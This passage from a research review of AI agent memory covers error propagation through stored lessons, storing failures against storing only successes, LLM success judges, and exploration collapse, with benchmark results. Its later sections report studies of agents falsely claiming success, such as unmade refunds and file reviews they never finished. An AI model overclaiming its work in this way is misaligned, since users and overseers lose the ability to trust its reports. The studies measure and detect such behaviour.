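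Wang and colleagues break the risk into three probabilities. They apply to a single occasion on which the model writes a lesson, and they assume some test that flags certain lessons as harmful:

- q is the probability that the model's source material includes a run in which the agent had a flagged lesson in view.
- α is the probability that the model then writes a lesson that is itself flagged.
- η is the probability that the system stores this new lesson.

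The probability that all three things happen is

q × α × η

If q is 40%, α is 30% and η is 50%, their product is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6%. Over 100 updates with the same probabilities, the system would store about six flagged lessons in this way.

This does not prove that bad lessons must multiply. α needs a comparison, because if the model also writes flagged lessons 30% of the time from runs that no flagged lesson touched, the old lessons have made no difference. The system may also remove bad lessons. If each flagged lesson has a 10% chance of deletion at every update, an inflow of 0.06 per update leaves an average of only 0.06/0.1 = 0.6 in the store. The probabilities can change too, and q falls to zero if the system never writes lessons from affected runs. Flagged lessons multiply only if each one leads to more than one new flagged lesson on average, which the formula does not measure.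 Wang and colleagues acknowledge these limits.

The formula shows that deleting a lesson does not delete the runs made under it or any lessons already drawn from those runs. A system can delete those later lessons too, but only if it can identify them.

### Whether error reproduction actually happens

Wang and colleagues looked for error reproduction in the records of six combinations of model and benchmark. They flagged a lesson if the agent's success rate was at least 5 points lower on test tasks where it had retrieved the lesson than on tasks where it had not. In most of the six combinations, lessons were more likely to be flagged if their source runs had involved a flagged lesson. The largest difference in the share flagged was 55 points, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

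This association does not establish causation. An agent retrieves lessons about hard tasks when it faces hard tasks, where it often fails. A good lesson about a hard task can therefore be flagged, and so can the next lesson on the same subject. A lesson drawn from many runs is also more likely to have a flagged lesson somewhere in its history. The flags are unreliable because three retrievals are enough to assign one. If the agent succeeds half the time on other tasks, a harmless lesson with three retrievals has a 50% chance of being flagged. Wang and colleagues give no group sizes and had not checked the reported totals against the underlying logs.

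A wrong lesson can also return without being passed on through old runs. Ye and colleagues' lesson writer kept recommending APIs because its instructions left out the fact that the agent could use only a browser. It could make that mistake from a run that no earlier lesson had influenced. Deleting the advice would not help here either, and the remedy would be to correct the instructions rather than clean up the old runs.

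To establish causation, researchers could plant a false lesson, let the agent work under it, delete it, and compare how often it reappears with how often it arises in an agent that never had it. Kwon's chain of running totals, with and without a planted mistake, comes close to this test. Correcting the mistake at the end restored the right total at most 19% of the time, and at most 8% after four or more steps. But the summaries in that chain carried forward a wrong number without the prices behind it, which is different from a model drawing a false rule from complete runs.

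A memory that stores a model's own answers can also recover from errors. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, had models answer factual questions from a store and add their answers to it, without deleting anything. In 220 trials, 90% of the records were false at the start. The store ended up mostly false in 173 of these trials, mostly true in 39, and in between in only 8, so an average would describe almost none of the trials.

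The outcome depended largely on how readily the model copied false records. If the model read k records at a time, falsehoods tended to spread when its rate of copying exceeded 1/k. This threshold correctly predicted the direction of change in 353 of 360 trials with real facts. The plausible safeguard of accepting only answers consistent with existing records backfired, and the false majority grew to 99.3% of the store. The system retrieved these isolated facts at random, so the threshold may not apply to lessons that an agent retrieves by similarity.

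### Removing everything that came from a mistake

If deleting one item is not enough, a system can try to find everything that came from it. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested six existing memory systems after someone deleted or corrected an item, or a tool changed. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items were still available to the agent. Their system first withdraws everything derived from the original item, then repairs what it can and restores only the repairs that pass a test.

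This brings the share of affected items still in use to zero, but only because the experiment supplied a complete record of which items came from which. *Always-On Agents* points out that this record is already lost in memories that rely on lossy summaries. Withdrawal also has a drawback, since on a set of tool-use tasks the system restored only 22% to 45% of the items that were candidates for repair.

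Many of the withdrawn items may have been fine. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied stored yes-or-no conclusions about fictional supply chains. If a conclusion needs only one of two facts to be true, it still stands when just one of them turns out to be false. In the paper's simulation, only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact were wrong afterwards. Leaving the wrong ones in memory lowered the model's accuracy on questions they affected from 99.6% to 90.7%.

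Chae and colleagues also found that a system may not need a complete record. They asked a model to note only the memories that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, following these notes reached about half of the dependent conclusions but 95% to 100% of the wrong ones. The same number of random links reached about two thirds of the wrong ones. In this simulation, each conclusion followed from stated facts by a fixed rule, so the system could recompute it. A lesson about heating food has no such rule, so a model that tries to rewrite it has to guess again.

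Deleting a wrong record can also remove information that the agent needs. *StateWise* (2026) describes a test in which one wrong record cut an agent's task success from 80.7% to 38.7%. Deleting the record reduced the harm but left the agent without information needed for the task.

### Guidance that lasts for one task

Wang and colleagues' system, Anti-Persistence, stores no lessons and discards its guidance after each task. It can show the agent past runs as they are, extract useful action patterns from successful runs, turn successful runs into a general plan, or write warnings based on failed ones.

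To choose among these, the system looks up to ten similar past tasks and scores each method m:

score(m) = average reward + c√(ln N / n)

The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus a small penalty if the model had to write guidance. Closer and more recent tasks count for more in the average. N is the number of past tasks the system looked up, n is the number that used method m, and c controls how strongly the system favours methods it has rarely tried. In the constructed egg example, warnings had an average reward of 0.65, and the system had used them in two of ten tasks. With c = 0.5, the bonus was 0.54 and the score was 1.19. The next best method scored 0.84, so the system wrote warnings.

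Wang and colleagues tested three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld after ten rounds of practice. The table shows average success rates:

| What the agent kept | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B | All nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.0% | 44.5% | 53.4% | 40.6% |
| Runs | 35.6% | 59.6% | 65.2% | 53.5% |
| Lessons | 33.0% | 52.3% | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Runs and lessons | 25.3% | 55.1% | 67.6% | 49.3% |
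| Runs, with temporary guidance (Anti-Persistence) | 43.9% | 67.5% | 68.2% | 59.9% |

Anti-Persistence had the highest average with every model. But the paper's title, *More Memory, Worse Agents*, overstates the findings. Agents that kept only lessons did better than agents with no memory in all nine settings. Adding lessons to stored runs lowered the average by about 10 points for Llama and 5 for Qwen, but raised it by 2 for Gemma, the strongest of the three without memory. With Gemma, Anti-Persistence averaged less than a point higher than lessons and stored runs together.

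Its 6.4-point lead over stored runs must come from the temporary guidance and from choosing when to write it, because neither system stores lessons. This is evidence for drawing lessons, as long as they are for the task at hand.

The more relevant test compares two versions of the same system, one that discards its guidance and one that stores it for later tasks:

| | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
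|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the old guidance helped in all four cases, and Llama did slightly worse on ALFWorld with the guidance than with no memory. The test doesn't show that error reproduction was responsible, because the agent could retrieve the old guidance directly, and advice written for one task may have been wrong for another. The test did not include Gemma, which had the least trouble with stored lessons.

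Better screening of lessons before storage gave mixed results. On WebShop, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review each of Qwen's new lessons. The success rate rose from 38.7% to 46.0% for the memory that kept only lessons, but fell from 56.0% to 44.0% for Anti-Persistence when they added the approved lessons to it. The approved lessons may still have been wrong for many tasks, or they may have competed with more specific guidance. AutoRefine, a system that regularly deletes its lowest-scoring lessons, averaged 46.7% over the nine settings, slightly below the memory that kept all its lessons. It also retrieves and writes lessons differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of deletion.

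In another small test, GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of correct and incorrect rules for 30 AppWorld tasks. Qwen's success rate was 23% with no rules, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones. The 3-point drop is about one task, so in this test the incorrect rules hurt Qwen mainly by leaving it without the improvement the correct ones gave. None of these smaller tests has an uncertainty estimate.

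Anti-Persistence also leaves open the indirect route that Wang and colleagues describe. Temporary guidance still shapes the agent's actions, and the resulting run stays in the store. If the guidance was to inspect the microwave, the stored run includes that inspection, and the model can infer the same guidance from it in a later task.

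## What is lost when only successes are stored

Models often misidentify why a run failed, so many designers leave failed runs out of memory. This avoids some bad lessons, but it also discards the agent's only record of what didn't work.

### Why designers leave failures out

One reason to store only successes is that agents imitate the runs they read. *Synapse* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents an agent that operates a computer by following examples. For each new task, it retrieves complete trajectories from similar tasks, and the model continues in the same pattern. Before deleting a file that ends in .gif, for instance, the agent might read a run that lists the files in a folder and then removes the right one. A failed run would give the agent mistakes to imitate.

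Space was also limited, because a single web page could fill the entire context window of models at the time. Synapse's examples were prepared demonstrations, so it had few failures to discard. It succeeded 99.2% of the time on 64 simple computer tasks.

AWM likewise builds workflows only from runs judged successful, because a routine taken from a failed run may have caused the failure. Wang and colleagues, who built AWM, tested it on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites such as a shop and a forum. GPT-4's success rate was 15.0% without AWM and 35.5% with it when pages were shown in the same format.

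Newer models gained less from AWM in tests by Ouyang and colleagues, who left out WebArena's map tasks. AWM raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 40.5% to 44.1% but lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 41.7% to 40.8%. Still, storing only successes can clearly help. Storing every run, by contrast, made Xiong and colleagues' agents perform worse than storing nothing new.

### Three good records and seven missing ones

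Suppose an agent requests ten refunds through a shop's web form. The form rejects orders more than 30 days old, so only three of the requests succeed. The agent also requests three refunds by email, and all three succeed.

| Method | Attempts | Successes | Records if only successes are stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web form | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Email | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The two methods now look equally reliable. The number of records is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, so a bad method that is used often can have more records than a good one. If the agent made ten more form requests with the same results, the store would hold six records for the form and still three for email.

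The agent has also lost the evidence about when the form works. The three successful runs may include the order dates, but they also include prices, products and addresses, and nothing marks the date as important. A failed request for an older order would help show that the date matters.

Dead ends and near misses disappear too. If the agent spent twenty steps looking for an old order on a page that lists only recent ones, it may search there again. A run that got nine steps right and the tenth wrong leaves no record either, although most of it was worth repeating.

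A memory that stores only successes can still contain mistakes, because an agent can make a mistake and still succeed. If the memory stores complete trajectories, it keeps both the mistake and the recovery. AWM keeps only the routine, and *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) notes that AWM has no mechanism for learning from recoveries or inefficient runs.

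### Adding failures to three memory systems

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether failures help by adding them to Synapse, AWM and their own ReasoningBank. They used WebArena's 187 shopping tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which solved 39.0% of them without memory:

| | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| AWM | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| ReasoningBank | 46.5% | 49.7% |

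The ReasoningBank paper concludes that its system can learn from failures, while the two systems it is compared with were not built to. This is plausible because ReasoningBank has separate instructions for failed runs and turns them into warnings. AWM's instructions ask for common routines, so a failed run probably produces a workflow that looks just like a useful one.

However, the changes amount to six more tasks for ReasoningBank, two more for Synapse and four fewer for AWM. With 187 tasks, chance could account for any of them. Failures also contributed less to ReasoningBank's result than its way of writing lessons did. With successes alone, it already scored 7.5 points above the agent without memory, and including failures raised its score by another 3.2.

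### Good and bad steps within the same run

Labeling a whole run a success or failure hides the good steps in failed runs and the bad steps in successful ones. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) describes a memory system that looks for both in each run. A model reads the run without seeing the correct answer, then writes up to two lessons about what worked and up to two about what didn't. The system keeps at most ten lessons of each kind and updates them after every 20 tasks.

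The agent, running on GPT-5.5, had to search for suitable tools among hundreds, choose the right ones and call them with the right inputs. Each version of the memory was tested on the same 720 tasks:

| Lessons in memory | Needed tools found | Needed calls made correctly | Share of its calls that were correct | Turns per task | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 66.0% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
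| From failures | 81.0% | 71.9% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| From successes | 78.7% | 70.5% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
| From both | 81.1% | 72.4% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

Lessons from failures helped the agent find more of the tools it needed, while lessons from successes helped it finish in fewer turns and make fewer wrong calls. In one task that required ten pieces of evidence, the agent without memory made one broad search and chose only 20% of the necessary tools. With either kind of lesson it chose 80%, taking ten turns with lessons from failures and five with lessons from successes. None of these runs produced a fully correct answer.

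All three kinds of memory significantly improved the final answers compared with no memory, but they did not differ significantly from one another. The combined memory's small lead could also come from its size, since it could hold twenty lessons instead of ten.

The study's "successes" include good steps from runs that failed overall, which AWM would throw away, so the study doesn't measure what AWM loses by discarding failed runs. The results are better evidence that lessons about what worked affect an agent's behaviour differently from lessons about what failed.

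The same paper reports results for DeepSeek-V3.2 on another benchmark of 200 tool-use tasks. The system with both kinds of lesson solved 69.8%, ReasoningBank 68.5%, AWM 54.5% and the agent without memory 45.0%. But ACE, which also learns from failed runs, solved only 43.0%, so learning from failures does not guarantee a useful memory.

### Failures work better as rules than as examples

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* that the better choice depends on how the memory is written. Their agent answered questions by searching Wikipedia. Half of the questions had no valid answer, for example because they rested on a false premise, and the agent was supposed to decline these or ask for clarification. The score weights correct answers at 70% and appropriate responses to unanswerable questions at 30%.

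The researchers built memories from 200 practice questions and tested them on 400 new ones. The table shows the scores with DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 41.6 without memory:

| Form of the memory | From successful runs | From failed runs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary of a run | 47.8 | 43.8 | 46.2 |
| One-sentence principle | 43.5 | 46.9 | 45.9 |
| Several short tips | 42.9 | 43.2 | 43.6 |

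Summaries worked best when they came from successful runs, and principles when they came from failed ones. One likely reason is that the agent can copy the way of searching described in a summary, and can learn from a principle what to avoid.

The finding about summaries is firmer than the one about principles. A second model, Qwen3-235B, scored 48.4 with summaries of successes, 39.5 with summaries of failures, and 42.0 without memory. With principles, it scored below 42.0 whether they came from successes or failures. The original memories contained unequal numbers of successful and failed runs. When Tan and colleagues evened out the numbers, summaries of successes were still best, but the best source for principles became less consistent.

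An agent's score can also rise while it gets worse at some questions. Across four existing memory systems and two question sets, memory raised DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of appropriate responses to unanswerable questions by 11.3 points but lowered its accuracy on answerable ones by 2.1 points. Memory mostly made the agent more cautious, and a store full of warnings might make it even more so.

### More tasks solved, and more tasks broken

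Lee and colleagues made the most direct comparison of lessons from successful and failed runs. They built memories from successful runs, failed runs or both, and tested them on ScienceWorld and PlanCraft, a simulation of crafting items in Minecraft. Agents scored higher with memories from failed runs alone than from successful runs alone, and highest with both. The ranking was the same whether or not the agent could open the runs the lessons came from.

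Failed runs had the advantage even though there were probably fewer of them than successful ones. Without memory, the agent solved 72% of the PlanCraft test tasks that involved familiar items, and the practice tasks involved the same items. A likely explanation is that failures occur where the agent needs help, while many lessons from successes describe things it would do anyway.

But lessons from failed runs alone also led to more Regression:

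| | Failed runs only | Successful and failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft, lessons alone | 9.3% | 5% |
| PlanCraft, lessons linked to their runs | 7.1% | 2% |
| ScienceWorld, lessons alone | 9.4% | 8% |
| ScienceWorld, lessons linked to their runs | 8.9% | 5% |

Lee and colleagues use the result to argue for linking lessons to their source runs. The links clearly helped less on ScienceWorld when the lessons came only from failures. The drop from 9.4% to 8.9% there amounts to one of 213 trials (71 tasks, three trials each). In both environments, adding successful runs reduced Regression more than adding links did.

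All these rates are below the 9.7% that chance alone produces across the paper's test sets, so they don't prove that lessons from failures break tasks. If the chance rate is similar on these two test sets, memories built from failures alone caused no net harm but did little to make the agent more reliable.

Individual lessons from failures can mislead. In the crafting task where two lessons conflicted, the model had blamed a valid procedure for a failed run and stored the wrong lesson as a result.

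### When a model decides what counts as success

A system can only discard the failures it recognizes. Lee and colleagues gave every system the true outcomes, but AWM and ReasoningBank normally rely on a model to judge whether a run succeeded. When Ouyang and colleagues checked their judge on the shopping tasks, it was right 72.7% of the time, so it mislabelled about 51 of the 187 runs.

How many failures enter a success-only store depends on how hard the tasks are. Let p be the agent's success rate and a the judge's accuracy, assumed to be the same for successes and failures. The share of stored "successes" that actually failed is

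(1 − p)(1 − a) / [(1 − p)(1 − a) + pa]

When a judge that is 72.7% accurate decides which attempts to store as successes, 27% of the stored attempts are actually failures if the agent succeeds half the time. This share rises to 60% if the agent succeeds only 20% of the time. On hard tasks, a store meant for successes could therefore contain mostly failures.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank with simulated judges, which they made by flipping some of the true labels at random. The judges' accuracy ranged from 100% down to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Perfect labels gave the best results, but success rates were similar with judges between 70% and 90% accurate. The researchers conclude that ReasoningBank tolerates errors in its labels.

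That conclusion may not apply to a system that stores only successes. ReasoningBank writes lessons from every run, so a wrong label changes the instructions for writing the lesson but doesn't decide whether the run is used. In AWM, a failure mislabelled as a success becomes a workflow. Random errors are also easier to tolerate than systematic ones. If a judge repeatedly accepts the same kind of failure, the agent will store the same mistake many times.

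### Failures that look like successes

Agents often report success after failing. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs from a simulated customer-service benchmark in which a program checks the final state of the database. An agent might tell a customer that a refund had gone through when the database contained no refund. Agents made such false claims in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but only 3% of failed telecom runs. The telecom rate may be lower because the simulated customer could also check the results, but telecom was the only setting where this was possible.

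The rate was higher in a second data set, from AppWorld, where agents reported success in 75.8% of the failures in which they gave an explicit verdict. This figure covers only two agent designs running on older models such as GPT-4o, and it excludes 3,120 runs that ended without a verdict.

The share of claimed successes that are false matters more for a memory store. The customer-service agents succeeded in 8,146 runs and falsely claimed success in 616. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of all claims were false, and 11% to 12% of those in airline and retail. Most records in a store that accepted these claims would be sound, but the bad ones would be concentrated in the tasks where agents fail most.

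Advani then had five models judge whether the agents had completed their tasks, using five different prompts. Their performance was measured by AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge rates a false success as more suspicious than a real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best judge reached 0.64. Giving judges the full task specification did not raise that figure. Judges rated runs with confident closing messages as more complete, whatever the actual outcome, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better without the closing message.

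The judges were much better at recognizing failures that the agent had admitted than those it had not. A judge can therefore be reasonably accurate overall and still miss the unadmitted failures, which matter most here. A success-only filter would remove many admitted failures but let many unadmitted ones into memory.

Advani reports that judges also failed on AppWorld, with a best AUROC of 0.54, but this test doesn't support the claim. Every run in it had failed, and half of the agents had admitted it. A perfect judge would mark all the runs as failed and so score about 0.5.

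A simple classifier that used word patterns in the runs did better on customer service. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When it flagged 10% of runs for review, it caught 72% of false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, but half of the flagged runs were false alarms. The classifier also needs training runs with known outcomes, and its AUROC dropped to about 0.7 or below when it moved between airline and retail tasks.

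Newer models still misreport their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review collections of files. The researchers checked the record of each run for at least one distinctive line from every file. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file completely. It falsely claimed a full review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%.

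Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. A judge that read only the final report could label such a run a success, and the agent might then learn to skip files. The record of the agent's actions would show which files it opened, so a program can check for skipped files without trusting the report.

### When failures help and when they mislead

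A failure is most informative next to a success on the same task, because the differences between the two runs suggest what went wrong. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by having ReasoningBank make five attempts at each shopping task and compare them before writing lessons. Counting the best of the five attempts, it solved 55.1% of tasks, compared with 52.4% when it drew lessons from each attempt separately. The difference is only five tasks, but comparing attempts can help show whether a failure came from a bad method or bad luck, which is hard to tell from a single failure. If two nearly identical attempts have different outcomes, bad luck is the more likely explanation.

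Without such a comparison, a wrong guess about the cause of a failure can lead an agent to reject a method that works. The summaries in Tan and colleagues' study show that a failed run is also risky as an example to copy. It is more useful as a warning that states when it applies, alongside lessons about what to do instead.

An agent can recover some of what a success-only store loses by recording how often each method works, without explaining any failures. In the refund example, a tally of three successes in ten attempts would show that the web form is unreliable. One unlucky failure would change the tally only slightly, whereas a lesson drawn from it could lead the agent to switch to a worse method.

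A tally still depends on correct labels. If the agent falsely reported success on three or four of the seven failed requests, and the judge labeled them as successes, the form would appear to have worked six or seven times out of ten.

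## How early successes stop the search for better strategies

If the first method that works is mediocre, an agent may keep using it because its memory contains nothing about the methods it has not tried. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *APEX*, call this exploration collapse: as its memory grows, an agent settles into a familiar routine and stops finding better ones. This can happen even when every lesson in memory is correct, and the agent's average score may rise in the meantime.

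### A safe route through a maze

Li and colleagues tested agents in a maze of 25 rooms. The agent read a description of its current room and the exits, and had 20 attempts of ten steps each. A Reflexion agent, which reads its own reflections on earlier attempts, found a route to a 40-point reward and kept taking it. It never found another room worth 80 points. The same model without memory wandered more widely and sometimes reached the 80-point room, but it could not remember the way and scored lower on average.

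The pattern was similar in three text adventure games, each played for 50 episodes. In most cases, the Reflexion agent had a higher average score than the agent without memory but a lower maximum. Over the last five episodes, the Reflexion agent averaged 29.6 points on Deephome, 5.0 on Ztuu and 3.0 on Zork3, while the agent without memory averaged 17.2, 0.0 and 2.8.

A lower maximum is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the best of 50 scores depends on how much the scores vary. An agent that becomes more consistent tends to lose its luckiest results along with its worst ones. The study used only one model, Gemini 3 Flash, and one memory method. It did not vary the size of the memory, so it cannot show that memory growth caused the collapse. Reflexion's notes describe what happened in past episodes, not what remains untried, and another kind of note might have had a different effect.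 Li and colleagues also built the remedy they recommend, so tests by other groups are stronger evidence.

Two such tests suggest that the habit does not require a lasting memory. In *OdysseyArena* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in which agents have to discover the rules, researchers read 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro and found that the agent settled too early on a poor strategy in 38 of them. They read only failures, so they cannot say how often settling early led to success.

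In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), three models chose 100 times between two planets, with the results so far listed in each prompt. Both planets paid out a quarter of the time. With the least random settings, the models chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs, whereas people in an earlier experiment split their choices about evenly. Sticking to one planet did not lower the expected payout, but an accidental early preference had become a habit even though the record in the prompt was complete and correct.

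An agent's routine can therefore depend on which tasks it happens to get first. *PATH-Bench* (2026) reports that giving agents the same tasks in a different order can change which agent ranks higher.

### How a habit shrinks the chance of discovery

Suppose that an agent has a route worth 40 points and that a free attempt, one in which it does not follow the old route, has a 5% chance of finding the route worth 80. If the agent makes free attempts in a share f of its episodes, its chance of finding the better route within 20 episodes is

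1 − (1 − 0.05f)²⁰

| Share of free attempts | Chance of discovery in 20 episodes | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64% | 20 episodes |
| 20% | 18% | 100 episodes |
| 5% | 5% | 400 episodes |

An agent that repeats its old route in 95% of episodes will probably not find the better one in a test of ordinary length. Its scores will still look steady and respectable.

Memory could also speed up the search if it directed the agent towards untried options rather than only towards its past successes. If the maze had 20 equally likely routes and the agent recorded which ones it had taken, it could try a new one each time and be certain to find the best route within 20 episodes. An agent that chose at random would have only the 64% chance shown in the table.

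### A map of what remains untried

APEX, the system that Li and colleagues propose, records untried options explicitly. It keeps a strategy map, a set of milestones such as collecting a lantern, with arrows showing which milestones must come first. For each milestone, the map stores the actions that achieve it, the number of attempts n, the average reward r̄ and the variance of the rewards. A milestone also gets part of the credit for later ones it makes possible, so finding a key earns credit even if only the treasure behind the door earns points.

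Every five episodes, in a step called fork discovery, a model reads summaries of the recent runs and looks for things the agent saw or could have done but never tried. It adds at most six of these to the map as new milestones. Fork discovery stops after episode 30 so that the agent spends the remaining episodes using what it has found.

During an episode, the agent considers every milestone whose prerequisites it has met. It draws a random score for each from a bell curve and pursues the one with the highest score:

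score ~ Normal(mean r̄, standard deviation √(variance / n))

This rule, known as Thompson sampling, favours milestones with a high average reward but sometimes picks those with uncertain rewards. Suppose one milestone has averaged 40 points over 20 attempts with a variance of 25, and another has averaged 30 over four attempts with a variance of 400. The standard deviations of their scores are about 1.1 and 10, and the agent picks the second milestone about 16% of the time. If the second still has the same average and variance after 16 attempts, the standard deviation of its score falls to 5 and the agent picks it only about 3% of the time.

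The agent always tries a new milestone before any familiar one. After a single attempt, the system sets the standard deviation to 100, which is more than most games' total scores, so one failure hardly counts against a milestone. About a third of the time, a milestone that earned nothing on its only attempt would still rank above one that reliably earns 40 points.

### Results on nine games and on websites

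Li and colleagues compared APEX with an agent that reads raw transcripts of its past episodes, with Reflexion and ACE, and with EvoTest, which revises the agent's prompt, memory and tools between episodes. The scores for the games are averages over the last five of 50 episodes. WebArena scores are the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the last three of five attempts:

| | No memory | Raw transcripts | Reflexion | EvoTest | ACE | APEX |
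|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zork1 | 39.8 | 46.0 | 59.8 | 42.0 | 46.0 | 73.0 |
| Balances | 11.0 | 13.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 23.0 |
| Zork3 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Temple | 6.2 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 20.8 |
| Pentari | 6.0 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 19.0 | 46.0 |
| Ludicorp | 13.6 | 17.0 | 35.0 | 48.0 | 19.2 | 58.8 |
| Deephome | 17.2 | 29.0 | 29.6 | 56.8 | 8.4 | 103.4 |
| Detective | 70.0 | 130.0 | 144.0 | 314.0 | 198.0 | 322.0 |
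| Ztuu | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 3.4 | 29.0 |
| WebArena | 42.3% | 50.5% | 44.3% | 49.9% | 48.6% | 55.9% |

APEX scored highest in every game. On Pentari, fork discovery added a milestone for opening a chest that the agent had come across but never deliberately tried to open, and the average score rose from 28 to 43. The small leads on Balances, Detective and Ztuu are less certain because the five consecutive episodes shared a memory and so were not independent tests.

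Reflexion beat the agent without memory in all nine games, so exploration collapse limited Reflexion's benefit in this comparison but did not eliminate it.

Exploration accounts for only part of APEX's lead, because the system also writes general lessons and diagnoses milestones that keep failing. Without fork discovery, it scored 65.0 on Zork1, 24.0 on Pentari and 5.0 on Ztuu. It still beat Reflexion on Zork1 and Pentari but lost its whole advantage on Ztuu. APEX also benefits from tracking uncertainty when it chooses milestones. With a simpler rule that picks the best-known milestone 90% of the time and a random one otherwise, it scored only 48.0, 35.0 and 1.0 on the same three games.

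Updating the map after every episode instead of every five lowered the Zork1 score to 34.6, below that of the agent without memory. Dylan Zhang and colleagues also found that frequent updates damaged stored lessons more than infrequent ones did.

The WebArena result is less informative about exploration collapse. A web task is either solved or not, so an agent that has found a working method can't score higher by finding another. APEX can gain on WebArena only by finding solutions to tasks that it was failing or solving unreliably.

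APEX again scored highest on the three games tested with DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, but Li and colleagues did not repeat the maze study with these models. They also acknowledge that APEX cannot discover a strategy if its past runs contain no hint of it.

### Twenty games with hidden rules

Games such as Zork are public, so a model may already know parts of them from training. To avoid this, *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with *APEX*, uses 20 newly written text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and working hard does not. Ten games present the same situation in every episode, while the other ten change the characters, objects or layout but keep the rules.

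Agents played 15 of the games for five episodes and the five hardest for ten, in three separate trials. The researchers scaled the scores so that 100 is the best possible score for a game, or an estimate of it, and gave the hardest games triple weight. The peak is the highest score in a trial, averaged over the trials. The table compares six ways of carrying experience from one episode to the next:

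| | Kimi K3: peak | average | Claude Opus 5: peak | average | GPT-5 Mini: peak | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.7 | 31.9 | 53.4 | 36.6 | 48.7 | 30.5 |
| Raw histories | 63.3 | 48.0 | 60.9 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 37.3 |
| Reflexion | 61.6 | 40.4 | 64.8 | 48.8 | 53.5 | 34.4 |
| EvoTest | 62.4 | 48.0 | 66.1 | 51.3 | 47.5 | 31.8 |
| ReasoningBank | 59.9 | 40.1 | 60.2 | 45.3 | 51.9 | 32.5 |
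| AWM | 56.1 | 37.0 | 50.7 | 37.8 | 47.0 | 28.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that complete records, or raw histories, can support better learning than rules or strategies drawn from them. With Kimi K3, raw histories had the highest peak score, though by less than a point, and tied with EvoTest on average score. Scores rose by 16.9 points from early to late episodes with raw histories, compared with 1.8 with EvoTest. With Opus 5, however, both EvoTest and Reflexion beat raw histories on peak and average scores. With GPT-5 Mini, raw histories had the best average score, but their peak was no higher than with no memory. The better form of memory therefore depends on the model, though chance may also have affected the results, since there were only three trials.

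These results also limit what can be concluded from the three text adventures. Memory raised the peak in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and memory method, and Reflexion raised it with all three models. This is probably partly because the agent without memory had only five or ten episodes, instead of 50, in which to reach a high score by chance. Wandering may also help less in these games because a high score often requires working out the rules.

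The program that runs the model mattered more than the memory method. In OpenCode, where the model can review earlier feedback, run calculations and check a plan before acting, Opus 5 reached a peak of 74.5, compared with 66.1 for the best memory method. It reached 81.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents.

Some agents improved more slowly when the situation changed between episodes. Over ten episodes in OpenCode, Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per episode when the situation stayed the same and by 2.23 when it changed. For Opus 5, the figures were 4.10 and 3.51. In a game about guessing a king's tastes, one GPT-5 Mini agent served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of its five episodes. The king had accepted some first-listed dishes and rejected others.

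### Do people explore more?

Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game. The best player's peak in each game averaged 84.3, compared with 81.8 for the best agent. This comparison favours people because it uses only the best of more than 20 players in each game, while each agent's score averages three trials. The average participant had a peak of 43.6, below every agent except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode.

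Li and colleagues attribute the top human players' success to broader exploration. In games that stay the same, they compared the three best human players of each game with agents running on Opus 5. The similarity between actions in consecutive episodes was 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents, where 1 means identical. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best in the next episode in 13 of 39 cases (33%), and agents in 52 of 238 (22%).

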